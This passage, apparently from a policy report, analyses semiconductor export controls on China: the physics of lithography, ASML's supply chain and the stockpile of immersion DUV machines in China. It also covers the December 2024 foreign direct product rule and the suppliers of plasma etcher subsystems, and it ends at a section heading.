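The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* compares a lithography machine to an old slide projector. Light shines through a mask, and the machine projects a shrunken image of one layer of the chip onto the wafer. According to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*, a light-sensitive coating then softens where the light falls, the fab washes the soft parts away, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the silicon underneath. A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps.

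The finest detail a machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the fab's process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

The better deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion machines also put a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. With a process factor (k) of 0.265, the smallest feature they can print is 38 nanometres.

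Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k of 0.32, they can print features of 13 nanometres. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machines must use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million, while an immersion machine costs $60 million to $80 million.

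A fab can get past the 38-nanometre limit by splitting a dense pattern across two or more exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. SMIC uses it to make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. (The "7" is a label for a generation of technology, and the lines on such a chip are wider.) About a dozen of the most critical layers need two to four exposures each. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a Chinese fab uses one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It also cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

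Multi-patterning also requires each exposure to align almost exactly with the last. Engineers call the misalignment overlay error, and governments use it to decide which immersion machines to control.

### Cymer and its rivals

ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. For immersion machines, Cymer makes argon fluoride lasers. For EUV machines, it makes the equipment that produces tin droplets and turns them into light, but the laser that hits the droplets comes from Trumpf of Germany. ASML also makes modules in Wilton, Connecticut, and has software developers in California. Its lenses and mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany.

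Immersion machines have a second laser supplier besides Cymer. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that Komatsu co-founded in 2000, makes the same type of laser, and ChinaTalk lists both companies among the vendors authorised to supply ASML's machines. ChinaTalk speculates that Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, could replace the lasers in Chinese fabs if the other two stopped delivering, but gives no example of a fab that has made the switch.

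A replacement laser must keep its light within an extremely narrow band of wavelengths, because the lens focuses different wavelengths at slightly different depths. Every pulse needs nearly the same energy, or some parts of the wafer will get too much light and others too little. The laser must exchange timing signals with the machine's control software, which belongs to ASML. The fab also has to qualify the new laser, because a small change in the light can alter the width of the printed lines. Gigaphoton has already done most of this work with ASML, but RSLaser would have to do it without ASML's help.

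The formula from the earlier section suggests that losing Cymer's lasers would be bearable for immersion machines. If Cymer supplies half of the lasers and the elasticity of substitution is 2, losing them would double the cost of lasers. If the laser is 5 percent of the machine's cost, the machine would become 5 percent more expensive. Both shares are invented. In the first year or two, the real limit would be how many lasers Gigaphoton could make.

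The EUV source has no such alternative. Gigaphoton worked on an EUV source for years, but ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it uses its own source. ASML couldn't escape US rules by moving Cymer's factory to the Netherlands, because the factory would still use American technology.

### An EUV machine below the threshold

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The United States began pressing the Netherlands that year to block such sales, according to a Reuters report copied on the SemiWiki forum. The Commerce Department had also looked for a way to stop the sale itself by checking whether American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, and found that they did not. The light source had no substitute, but this did not affect the result because the de minimis rule counts parts by price.

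The United States could have stopped Cymer from sending EUV sources to the Netherlands. But ASML needed the same sources for the machines it sold to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, so carrying out the threat would have hurt American chipmaking too.

The Dutch government let the licence lapse in mid-2019. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) credits the first Trump administration with working with the Dutch on this and calls the strategy remarkably successful. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one had reached China anyway. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) notes that ASML denied this and that nobody has published evidence to support the suspicion.

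ASML was the only seller of EUV machines, so one government could stop every sale. Nikon in Japan also makes immersion machines, so stopping all sales of those required at least two governments.

### Which models each rule reaches

The Dutch government controlled the better immersion machines first. Since September 2023 ASML has needed a licence to export the NXT:2000i and more advanced models, including the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. These machines have an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. The government later partly revoked a licence it had given ASML for the two newest models.

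In October 2023 BIS announced the zero de minimis limit for less advanced immersion machines, those with an overlay error above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, which in ASML's range are the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The limit applied only if the buyer would use the machine to develop or make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better. Fitting a Gigaphoton laser would not have freed a machine from this limit unless ASML also replaced every other controlled American part.

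| In force from | Government | ASML machines | Chinese buyers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | All EUV machines | All, in practice a ban |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i, NXT:2100i | All, by licence |
| November 2023 | United States (zero limit) | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | Fabs making advanced chips |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | All, by licence |

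DUV machines that work without water fall outside all four, as do immersion machines with a larger overlay error.

The American limit covered Dutch machines for only about ten months, until the carve-out for countries with matching controls took effect in September 2024. ASML then applied to the Dutch government, instead of the US government, for licences for the two older models. The Dutch licence requirement reaches more buyers than the American limit did, because it covers every fab in China. But the Dutch government decides case by case and has often approved the NXT:1980i. It has not explained how it chooses which Chinese fabs may have one.

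The gap results from how the governments classify buyers. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticised the controls for barring advanced DUV machines only from particular Chinese companies and allowing exports to the rest of the country. The same NXT:1980i can make 28-nanometre chips for cars or 7-nanometre chips for AI. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Congress that Chinese companies buy it to make older chips, then stockpile it or divert it to more advanced production lines.

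### About 90 machines a year

The fullest count of what reached China is in *DUV Immersion Lithography*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank in Washington. Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, wrote it with Saif Khan, who also wrote the 2019 paper and later advised the White House and the Commerce Department. An article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026), sets out the report's figures.

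Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 ASML immersion machines between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were more advanced NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, and about 45 were older. The count leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China, and it doesn't subtract machines that fabs have retired or re-exported.

Chinese imports of the NXT:1980i rose sharply after the Dutch announced their first restrictions in 2023. Chinese fabs bought about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. Two-thirds of the NXT:1980i machines they have imported arrived in those two years. Because the controls were limited, buyers had warning and could still stockpile a good machine, which is the danger Fishman sees in tightening controls by small steps.

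The American Enterprise Institute reached a similar figure using a different method. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024. If Chinese buyers took 70 percent of them, as they did of its DUV sales, they got about 90 machines.

Many of China's immersion DUV machines are probably making older chips, although *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) presents the whole fleet as a stockpile for advanced ones. The Center is concerned that this could change. It describes three ways to divert a machine bought for an older process: the owner can upgrade the production line, move the machine or its key parts to a restricted fab, or send half-finished wafers between fabs so that each does some of the steps.

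ASML has come to depend less on sales to China. China accounted for 29.1 percent of its total sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. China's share of machine sales alone fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, then to 19 and 14 percent in the first two quarters of 2026. ASML attributes part of the 2024 peak to late delivery of earlier orders. China's share also depends on how many EUV machines ASML sells to other countries, so the fall doesn't prove that Chinese fabs are buying many fewer immersion machines. China still took 60 to 70 percent of ASML's immersion shipments from early 2024 to early 2026.

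China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's machine sales and 29.1 percent of its total revenue in 2025. Machines make up about three-quarters of ASML's sales and servicing most of the rest, which implies that servicing in China earned about 4 percent of its revenue. ASML could lose roughly that much from a ban on servicing alone, and a ban on new machines would cost it several times as much. ChinaTalk says servicing in China can bring in as much as 25 percent of an allied toolmaker's income, which is far too high for ASML.

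### A ceiling on China's AI chips

The Center uses its count to estimate how many AI chips China could make if it never received another immersion machine. Brown told ChinaTalk in an October 2026 interview that, by this estimate, the existing machines could support roughly a tenth of US production through 2035.

The estimate assumes that China moves every machine to its most advanced fabs and uses them only for AI chips. It also assumes that China learns to make its own etching and deposition machines, which US rules now restrict, so that lithography is the only limit. The real figure would be lower if either assumption failed. The Center also assumes that China will not make enough good immersion machines of its own until some time in the 2030s, and the figure would be higher if it did so sooner. Chinese companies planned only five such machines in 2026 and around 20 in 2027, according to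 The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage* (2026).

Lianhe Zaobao reports one part of the Center's estimate. In a fab with enough of the other equipment, one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor made from two large dies. The American Enterprise Institute's figures allow a rough check. A machine that printed 275 wafers an hour without stopping would make 2.4 million passes a year, enough for 24,000 finished wafers if each needs about 100 passes. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, but the Center's 100,000 chips need only 200,000 good dies, or about 8 per wafer. A machine that worked half the time in a fab where one die in five was good would produce about that many. If the Center did assume performance that poor, better yields would raise the maximum number of chips one machine could support.

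The ceiling is also far above what China makes now. At 100,000 chips each, 270 machines could support 27 million chips a year. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 chips, or about 3 percent of that. Other equipment, memory chips and low yields must therefore be holding back production today. A ban on new immersion machines would do little to limit China's AI chip production until Chinese fabs solved those problems.

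The "tenth" depends as much on US output as on China's. If 27 million chips are a tenth of US output, then US output has to reach the equivalent of 270 million chips a year, presumably including those that American companies order from TSMC. That requires both many more chips and much better ones. If US output reached only half that level, the same Chinese machines could make the equivalent of a fifth of it.

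In Brown's other scenario, China imports machines at the 2024–2025 rate, and he thinks it could reach near parity, or even parity, with the United States in ten years. Importing ninety machines a year until the end of 2035 would bring China's fleet to about 1,200, three and a half times its present size, but would raise China's maximum output only from a tenth of US output to a little over a third. Closing the rest of the gap would require slower growth in the United States or faster progress in Chinese fabs. Brown's scenario includes similar changes, with US production tapering off while China's speeds up and favours AI.

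Both authors want a complete ban on immersion machines for China, and the ten-year horizon they chose suits their case. Still, the physical argument is strong, because an existing fleet can print only a limited number of wafers, however its owners use the machines.

### Running without ASML

That fleet also has to keep working until 2035. ASML stations engineers full-time at its customers' fabs to maintain and calibrate the machines and swap parts. According to the American Enterprise Institute, immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced fabs, but the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies continue to do so. The MATCH Act would try to end this Dutch and Japanese servicing.

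The laser is one of the parts that wear out, because the electrical discharges that produce its light gradually use up the gas and erode the electrodes in its chamber. Lasers for immersion machines fire up to 6,000 pulses a second, and a chamber lasts for some tens of billions of pulses. A laser that fires a quarter of the time produces about 47 billion pulses a year, so each laser should need a new chamber roughly once a year.

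According to ChinaTalk, some experts think all the machines would be inoperable within a year of losing service, but it doesn't name the experts or give their method. A year would make sense if every fab ran all its machines until a part such as the laser chamber failed and nobody could supply another.

Fabs can do better by stripping some machines for parts to keep others running. Suppose a chamber lasts one year of use and the chambers in the fleet are half worn on average. If all the machines run, they stop after six months on average, and the last one stops after a year. If the fabs run one machine in ten and take chambers from the rest, the working tenth lasts about five years. By the Center's figure, thirty-four machines could support 3.4 million Ascend 910C equivalents a year, or half that if half the machines had to make memory. Both numbers are well above Huawei's target for 2026.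 However, the fabs would lose the other chips that the idle machines had been making.

This calculation covers only parts that fit other machines and don't age while idle, and it excludes spares that fabs have already stored. After an engineer replaces a lens or a faulty sensor, however, the machine may need ASML's own tools and software to work accurately.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese fabs would stop if ASML left. ASML hires most of its field engineers in China, some through subcontractors, and they could then work for the fabs, probably for higher pay. Some specialised jobs need people from the Netherlands or other countries. ChinaTalk expects parts to be a bigger problem than staff, although unauthorised vendors already sell copies made from leaked designs. If the machines did fail, it thinks advanced chipmaking in China might not recover for some years.

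By contrast, *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, November 2026) favors continuing to sell some immersion machines to China, since fabs that can buy from ASML have little reason to help a domestic rival learn. Its pseudonymous author, who claims 30 years in lithography, estimates that 350 immersion scanners worth more than $25 billion are working in China, but doesn't estimate how long they would run without ASML. The essay assumes that a Chinese toolmaker would take over the servicing, and warns that the company would then be free to take the machines apart and collect the data they generate, which ASML uses to improve its machines and which even the fabs can't see.

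That last point fits how new suppliers improve, which is through customers finding faults. The warning about copying is harder to judge because it rests on one anonymous engineer's experience. Gilli and colleagues, writing about EUV, argue that physical access can reveal components and some design choices, but not the knowledge of how to integrate them, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine. Their argument counts against both fears in the debate over servicing. If Chinese companies can't learn maintenance from the machines, the fleet will deteriorate sooner and be hard to copy. If they learn it quickly, a servicing ban achieves little and speeds up the competitor's progress.

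The US government can control some of the parts more directly than the machines. A laser chamber made in San Diego is of American origin, so BIS can require a licence for it without the FDPR or Dutch consent. A chamber from Gigaphoton is a Japanese product, so to control it BIS would need either an American link in it or the Japanese government's help.

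## The December 2024 rule that counts any chip in a machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made it much easier for foreign equipment to come under US control. A foreign chipmaking machine can be covered because it contains a single chip from a fab that uses American tools. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had to comply with its provisions on machines from 31 December.

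BIS said it made the change because Chinese companies had kept buying foreign machines that the earlier controls did not cover. Making many of these machines, or the chips inside them, depended on American technology. BIS argued that, for consistency, a machine that needs a licence when it comes from the United States should also need one when it comes from abroad and contains a "critical component" that nobody could have made without American technology. But the rule applies whether or not the chip is critical, so a chip that lights a warning lamp counts as much as one that controls the process.

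### Two sets of machines and buyers

BIS added two versions of the FDPR. The China-wide version, paragraph (k), applies to any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It covers machines that BIS considers "used exclusively or designed specifically" for making advanced chips, including certain machines that fill tiny contacts with tungsten and cleaning machines that dry wafers with carbon dioxide.

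The footnote 5 version, paragraph (e)(3), covers a much wider range of machines, including older ones, but only for buyers with that footnote on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's briefing slides, *Advanced Computing SME Rule*, count 16 such buyers. The Entity List as a whole gained 140 entries that day. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the 16 include affiliates of SMIC and the chipmakers SwaySure, PXW and JHICC.

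BIS also loosened some controls. It moved seven types of machine, including some for etching, annealing (brief heating) and cleaning, from its strict list to a new category called 3B993. These machines help make advanced chips but also have established uses in making older ones, so BIS decided not to require a licence for the whole of China. It kept them under the footnote 5 version.

Both versions apply the FDPR's usual tests to the machine itself, and also cover a machine that contains something made in a plant with essential American equipment. BIS gives chips as the example, but the text uses the word "commodity", so a power transistor or a silicon pressure sensor could also count if its maker used the same kinds of tool.

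A toolmaker rarely knows which machines made the chips it buys. BIS addressed this with Red Flag 26, one of eight warning signs it added to its guidance for exporters. If a listed machine contains at least one chip, the seller must assume that the rule may cover the machine and resolve whether it does before shipping. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume any chip has passed through at least one of them. To rebut this presumption, a seller would need the equipment lists of every fab, packaging company and testing company behind its chips, which chipmakers seldom share.

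### A Korean cleaning machine

Suppose a South Korean company sells a $3 million cleaning machine with German pumps, Japanese valves and no American parts. Its controller is an ordinary $4 chip from a Taiwanese fab that uses American tools. The machine has no American content under the 25 percent de minimis rule, but the December rule puts it under US jurisdiction because of the chip, if the machine is of a listed type and is going to a covered buyer.

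Whether the company then needs a licence depends on what the machine does:

- If it dries wafers with carbon dioxide in the way that BIS lists, the company needs a licence to sell it to any buyer in China.
- If it strips polymer residue and copper oxide from wafers in a vacuum, it belongs to 3B993. The company needs a licence only when a footnote 5 buyer is involved.
- If it belongs to one of the older listed categories, the company can ship it from South Korea without a licence, even to a footnote 5 buyer.

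South Korea could remove the first two requirements by adopting equivalent controls. For the China-wide version, BIS defines equivalent controls as putting the machine on the national control list and applying the same policy to licence applications.

The toolmaker gains nothing by changing its other suppliers, because the machine already had no American parts. Buying the controller from a Japanese or German fab probably wouldn't help either, since those fabs also use American tools.

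Using a chip made in the United States does not avoid US control either. The "contains" test covers only chips made outside the country, so BIS added a matching de minimis rule with a limit of zero. If a listed machine contains an American chip that is itself on the Commerce Department's control list, the machine falls under US control, however little the chip cost. Other American parts still count under the ordinary percentage limit, so an American valve with no electronics would not have this effect.

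The two provisions leave a small gap. An American chip too simple to be on the control list doesn't trigger the zero limit, and if the company that made it also packaged and tested it in the United States, the "contains" test doesn't apply to it. A machine with only such chips might escape both provisions. But most controllers fast enough for a modern machine are probably on the list, and many American chipmakers package their products in Asia.

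### A controller without American tools

The direct way to avoid the rule is to find chips from a production line with no essential American equipment. This is easier than what TSMC would have faced in 2020, because controller chips don't need the most advanced process, and Japanese and European companies make most kinds of older tool. The chips' designers could still use American software, since the "contains" test depends only on the plant and its equipment.

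The remaining conditions are still strict. BIS counts packaging and testing as part of a chip's production, so packaging and testing lines would also have to be free of essential American equipment. Age doesn't exempt a factory, because the listed technology includes designs for older chipmaking and test equipment. Even a Japanese tool on the line might count as American, as in TSMC's case.

The small number of chips involved may be an even bigger obstacle. Suppose the Korean company builds 200 machines a year with 100 chips in each, or 20,000 chips in total. If each chip measures 5 by 5 millimetres, a 300-millimetre wafer holds about 2,700, so the company needs about eight wafers a year. A hundred such toolmakers would need 800 wafers, or half a day's work for a fab that processes 50,000 a month. No foundry would remove its American tools for so little business, especially since the orders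 would be divided among many designs, each with its own masks and tests.

Chinese fabs have their own reasons to avoid American tools, so a suitable line is most likely to appear in China. A Korean toolmaker could then buy Chinese controllers for the machines it sells to China. It would still have to show that the Chinese tools on that line were not direct products of American technology.

The cleaning machine is an extreme case of the earlier fifty-link calculation, because every machine on the list now contains the link that is hardest to replace. Whether a toolmaker can replace American pumps, valves and generators no longer affects BIS's jurisdiction.

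### Countries inside and outside the exemption

BIS exempted 33 countries from most of these requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and most of the European Union. BIS says it did so because their governments belong to international export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the authority to control important machines themselves. They must have this authority, but BIS does not require them to use it in the same way as the United States. South Korea is not exempt, although it also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so membership alone does not explain the exemptions.

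The exemption depends on where the exporter is located as well as who owns it. The table shows when a seller needs an American licence for a machine that contains a covered chip:

| Exporter | Machines for advanced chips only, to any buyer in China | 3B993 machines, to a footnote 5 buyer | Other listed machines, to a footnote 5 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese or Dutch company at home | No | No | No |
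| Its subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korean company at home | Yes | Yes | No |
| Taiwanese, Israeli, Singaporean or Malaysian company at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Equivalent national controls would change each "yes" in the first column of answers, and the South Korean one in the second.

The rule therefore restricts Taiwanese and Israeli toolmakers more than South Korean ones. Israel's Nova and Camtek make machines that measure and inspect wafers, a field where BIS added several new controls. Both companies are listed in New York, so they have a lot to lose by defying an American rule. Singapore and Malaysia matter mainly because American and other foreign toolmakers have factories there.

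The location test also applies inside China. If a Japanese toolmaker's Chinese subsidiary redirects a 3B993 machine from its original buyer to a footnote 5 fab, the subsidiary needs an American licence, because BIS treats a change of user within a country as a transfer. BIS doesn't treat it as a transfer when a machine moves from a warehouse to the fab it was always meant for.

None of the toolmakers in the five bound countries is publicly known to have built a machine without covered chips. Those that have not built one can apply for a licence, give up the sale or risk shipping without a licence. BIS expected only 75 more licence applications a year from the whole rule, which also introduced controls on the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. It expected 306 notices a year of shipments under a new exemption for older equipment, which only one listed company could use at first. The low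 estimate for licence applications suggests that BIS expected most companies in the bound countries to give up the restricted sales or have few of them.

BIS considers licence applications under the footnote 5 version case by case if an unrestricted foreign machine can do the same job, unless the buyer's Entity List entry sets a different policy. A Korean company, for example, could point to a Japanese cleaning machine that the fab can buy without an American licence. This test is much easier to pass than the formal foreign availability test, because the applicant doesn't have to show that the alternative is available in sufficient quantity.

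The exemption also limits the damage to Chinese fabs. In a made-up example, American companies have 30 percent of Chinese sales of one kind of machine, Japanese and Dutch companies 45 percent, companies in the five bound countries 10 percent and Chinese companies 15 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, an American embargo raises the fabs' costs by 43 percent. If the five countries join, the total increase is 67 percent. If the Japanese and Dutch companies also stopped selling, costs would rise to nearly seven times their original level. Almost all of the further increase that the new rule could cause would therefore come from the sales that BIS exempted.

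### Industry's objections in 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended the rule in January 2025 and gave companies more time to comment. It had received 13 comments by mid-March. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) lists one the association filed on 28 February, among several objections and suggestions it had sent about chip controls since the start of 2024.

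The US-China Business Council, which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, made the most direct argument about designing out American parts, predicting a global move away from American component suppliers. It said that expecting toolmakers to trace every chip in their machines was "unrealistic". It also said the suppliers would have to charge their remaining customers, the American toolmakers, higher prices, making American machines less competitive too.

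The complaint about tracing is convincing, and BIS more or less concedes it in Red Flag 26 by relying on a presumption instead of the facts. The prediction about suppliers is less convincing. If a Korean toolmaker replaces an American power generator with a German one, the German generator still contains chips, and BIS presumes that those were made with American tools too. The company would pay to redesign its machine and still be under the rule. Satellite makers had a better reason to switch in 1999, because for a time they could sell to China once they had removed the parts that counted as munitions.

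Toolmakers may still switch away from American parts so that they have less to lose if BIS cuts them off, or because they find the rules hard to follow and expect them to change again. Switching for either reason weakens American control over time, but it does not give a toolmaker the quick legal escape that the council's argument implies.

The council proposed that the two versions apply only to products with "more than 10 percent US-origin ICs" (chips). It did not say how to measure the share. If the share is measured by the machine's value, the change would exempt almost every machine, since $30,000 worth of chips would be only 1 percent of the Korean company's $3 million product. If it is measured as the share of the machine's chips that are American, a toolmaker could get below the limit by buying chips from Taiwan instead of the United States. That would hurt American chipmakers and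 give toolmakers the incentive to avoid American chips that the council wants to remove.

When the council surveyed members about the main effects of export controls, 48 percent said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 30 percent said they had lost sales to other foreign competitors. The answers concern American export controls in general, so they don't show what the December rule did, and they don't measure the value of the lost sales.

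The council also objected that BIS restricts American companies' servicing work in China while no allied government has equivalent limits. It asked BIS to assess what Japanese, German, Dutch and South Korean companies can supply before restricting American sales. If Japanese companies take sales that American companies must refuse, as the council's evidence about foreign competitors suggests, BIS could restore equal treatment by relaxing the American controls, as the council wants, or by ending Japan's exemption.

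### Tracing one chip

An inspector who opened the Korean machine could read the markings on its controller chip, and a specialist laboratory could often work out which foundry made it, but neither could tell from the chip whose machines had etched or tested it. American toolmakers know which fabs bought their machines, and exporters must keep records that BIS can inspect. BIS could therefore build a case from evidence of which fab made the chip and the sales records of companies such as Applied Materials and KLA, which would often show whether that fab had American tools.

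Learning about the sale is harder, because BIS has to find out that a particular machine went from South Korea to a particular Chinese fab, and the toolmaker itself may not know where it ended up. Several of the other new warning signs concern this problem. They include a distributor with no factory ordering a machine that suppliers normally install themselves, a new customer with the same senior engineers as a listed company, and a buyer whose building is connected by a bridge or tunnel to one that makes advanced chips. TSMC's chips reached Huawei through another customer despite TSMC's size and experience with the rules, so smaller toolmakers will probably miss some diversions too.

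The footnote 5 version is easier to evade through an intermediary than the China-wide version because it applies only to a short list of names. Under the new versions, a company can sell a 3B993 machine to an unlisted fab without an American licence, and the fab may later pass it on. The seller would be at fault only if it knew, or had reason to know, that this would happen. Not knowing how the chip was made is a weaker defence, because the knowledge requirement in the text of both versions concerns the buyer or the destination, and the test for the chip depends on how it was actually made.

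Companies with much to lose will probably comply with the presumption without any investigation, because their lawyers will see that the machine contains a chip and advise them to get a licence. A small company with no American customers, suppliers or investors has less to fear, and BIS would find it hard to justify the effort of proving a case over a $4 controller. BIS is more likely to act against such a company because of where it sold the machine than because of the chip's value.

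### What Tokyo Electron's exemption shows

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, earned more than 40 percent of its revenue in China in fiscal 2025. Its etching, deposition and cleaning machines compete with American ones and contain many chips. If Japan weren't on the list of exempt countries and had no equivalent controls, Tokyo Electron would need American licences to sell 3B993 machines to footnote 5 buyers, and its most advanced machines to anyone in China, even if it replaced its American parts. Its freedom to sell therefore depends much more on BIS's exemption for Japan and on Japanese export licences than on how many American parts it can replace.

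If BIS removed the exemption, the company's incentives would favour obeying the rule. Suppose, on the harshest assumption, that a cut-off would cost it all its revenue, and that profits are proportional to sales. If the rule threatened all its Chinese sales, defiance would be more profitable than obeying only if the chance of a cut-off were below about 40 percent. Fewer sales are actually at risk, because many of its Chinese customers make older chips and are not on the list. If a quarter of its Chinese sales were at risk, the chance would have to be below about 10 percent.

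American companies would also suffer from a cut-off. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive film and develop the pattern afterwards, and fabs in the United States need them as much as fabs in Taiwan do. The US government would therefore be reluctant to carry out its harshest threat, as with Cymer's light sources for ASML. If Tokyo Electron defied the rule, Chinese fabs could still buy from it, while American fabs might lose a supplier they can't easily replace.

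The other reason for restraint is how the Japanese government might respond. Britain and France ordered their companies to fulfil the pipeline contracts in 1982, and Japan could do something similar if it faced losing a large export market. It could also stop cooperating on its own export controls, which cover machines that the American rules reach only with difficulty. BIS can avoid this dispute by exempting Japan, but then it has to accept Tokyo's decisions about which Chinese fabs may buy Japanese machines.

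The exemption can also be read as a reward for the controls Japan adopted in 2023. But Japan got its exemption outright, while South Korea has to match the American list and, for the most sensitive machines, American licensing policy. Iceland and Luxembourg also got outright exemptions, though neither has toolmakers of comparable importance, so the list seems to follow alliances and existing cooperation more than a careful comparison of controls.

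BIS wrote a rule broad enough to cover Tokyo Electron but exempted the company, so the limit on American power was political. The MATCH Act would test that limit by ending the exemption for allies whose controls fall short.

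## The American subsystems inside a plasma etcher

The December 2024 rule covers a foreign machine because of the chips in it, no matter who made the other parts. Those parts matter more to Chinese toolmakers, which buy them abroad to build their own machines. Controls on parts slow these companies only if they can't buy equivalents elsewhere.

Some American parts are easier to replace than others, even within one machine. The plasma etcher is a useful example because American, Japanese and Chinese companies all make etchers, and machines that deposit thin films use many of the same subsystems.

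### How an etcher cuts

After lithography prints a pattern on a wafer, an etcher removes the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The wafer sits in a vacuum chamber, and the machine lets in a gas such as carbon tetrafluoride at about one forty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Radio-frequency power knocks electrons off some gas molecules and breaks others apart, producing a plasma. Fluorine atoms from the plasma combine with silicon to form another gas, which pumps remove. An electric field pulls ions straight down onto the wafer, so the bottom of a trench etches much faster than its sides.

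*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025) describes etchers that use gases hotter than the surface of the Sun and must stop at the right atomic layer across billions of features. That temperature refers to the electrons, and the wafer stays far cooler. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

### Power

The radio-frequency generator turns mains electricity into power at 13.56 megahertz or another standard frequency. Advanced etchers have several generators, because higher frequencies mainly create the plasma and lower ones mainly accelerate the ions. Even 1 percent too much power matters. If the etch rate rises in proportion, a step meant to cut 100 nanometres goes 1 nanometre too deep, which is several layers of atoms.

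The main American generator suppliers are MKS, of Massachusetts, and Advanced Energy, of Colorado. Their rivals include Daihen and Kyosan in Japan, Trumpf in Germany, Comet in Switzerland and New Power Plasma in South Korea. Hengyunchang, of Shenzhen, makes generators for Chinese toolmakers.

Between the generator and the chamber sits a matching network, a box of adjustable capacitors and coils. Engineers design generators to drive a load of 50 ohms, and any other load reflects some of the power back:

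share of power reflected = |(Z − 50) ÷ (Z + 50)|²

Z is the load's impedance, a complex number that combines its resistance with its tendency to store and return energy. A plasma might have an impedance of 5 − 50i ohms, in which case it would reflect 82 percent of the power. The matching network transforms this load to about 50 ohms and keeps adjusting as the plasma changes.

MKS and Advanced Energy sell both matching networks and generators, as do Daihen and Comet. Comet also makes the vacuum capacitors inside many networks. Few other companies supply these capacitors, so an American network may depend on a Swiss part.

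### The chuck

An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer in place with an electric force and controls its temperature. Helium flows behind the wafer to carry heat into the chuck. The helium is typically at 20 torr, about a thousand times the pressure of the gas in front, and pushes a 300-millimetre wafer upwards with a force equal to the weight of 19 kilograms. The chuck's ceramic layer must hold the wafer against this force, keep the wafer's temperature almost even, and withstand the plasma at its own edges.

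Lam Research and Applied Materials design many of their own chucks. Japanese companies such as Shinko Electric, NGK Insulators and TOTO have long experience with the ceramics, and MiCo makes them in South Korea. Chinese suppliers include U-Precision, of Beijing. No independent American company has a position in chucks comparable to MKS's in generators.

### Gas, valves and pumps

A flow controller measures the gas entering the chamber and adjusts a small valve to keep the flow steady. MKS and Brooks Instrument make them in the United States, but the largest supplier, Horiba, is Japanese, as is Fujikin. Sevenstar, which is linked to the Chinese toolmaker Naura, sells them in China. Many flow controllers share standard mounting dimensions and communication protocols, so an engineer can often fit a rival's model without redesigning the gas system.

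A larger valve between the chamber and the pump controls the pressure. The Swiss company VAT is the leading maker of vacuum valves, and MKS also makes pressure-control valves. The American companies Swagelok and Parker Hannifin compete with Fujikin in making the smaller valves in the gas lines. Kinglai is a Chinese supplier.

Most of the pumps come from outside the United States. Edwards, a British company owned by Atlas Copco of Sweden, competes with Ebara and Shimadzu of Japan and Pfeiffer Vacuum of Germany. LOT Vacuum in South Korea and KYKY in China also make pumps.

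In an etcher with a 30-litre chamber at 20 millitorr, with 300 cubic centimetres of gas (measured at atmospheric pressure) entering each minute, new gas replaces the old about six times a second. A valve that responds a second late therefore disturbs the process, and the toolmaker has to retune the controls when it changes one of these parts.

### Sensors and control electronics

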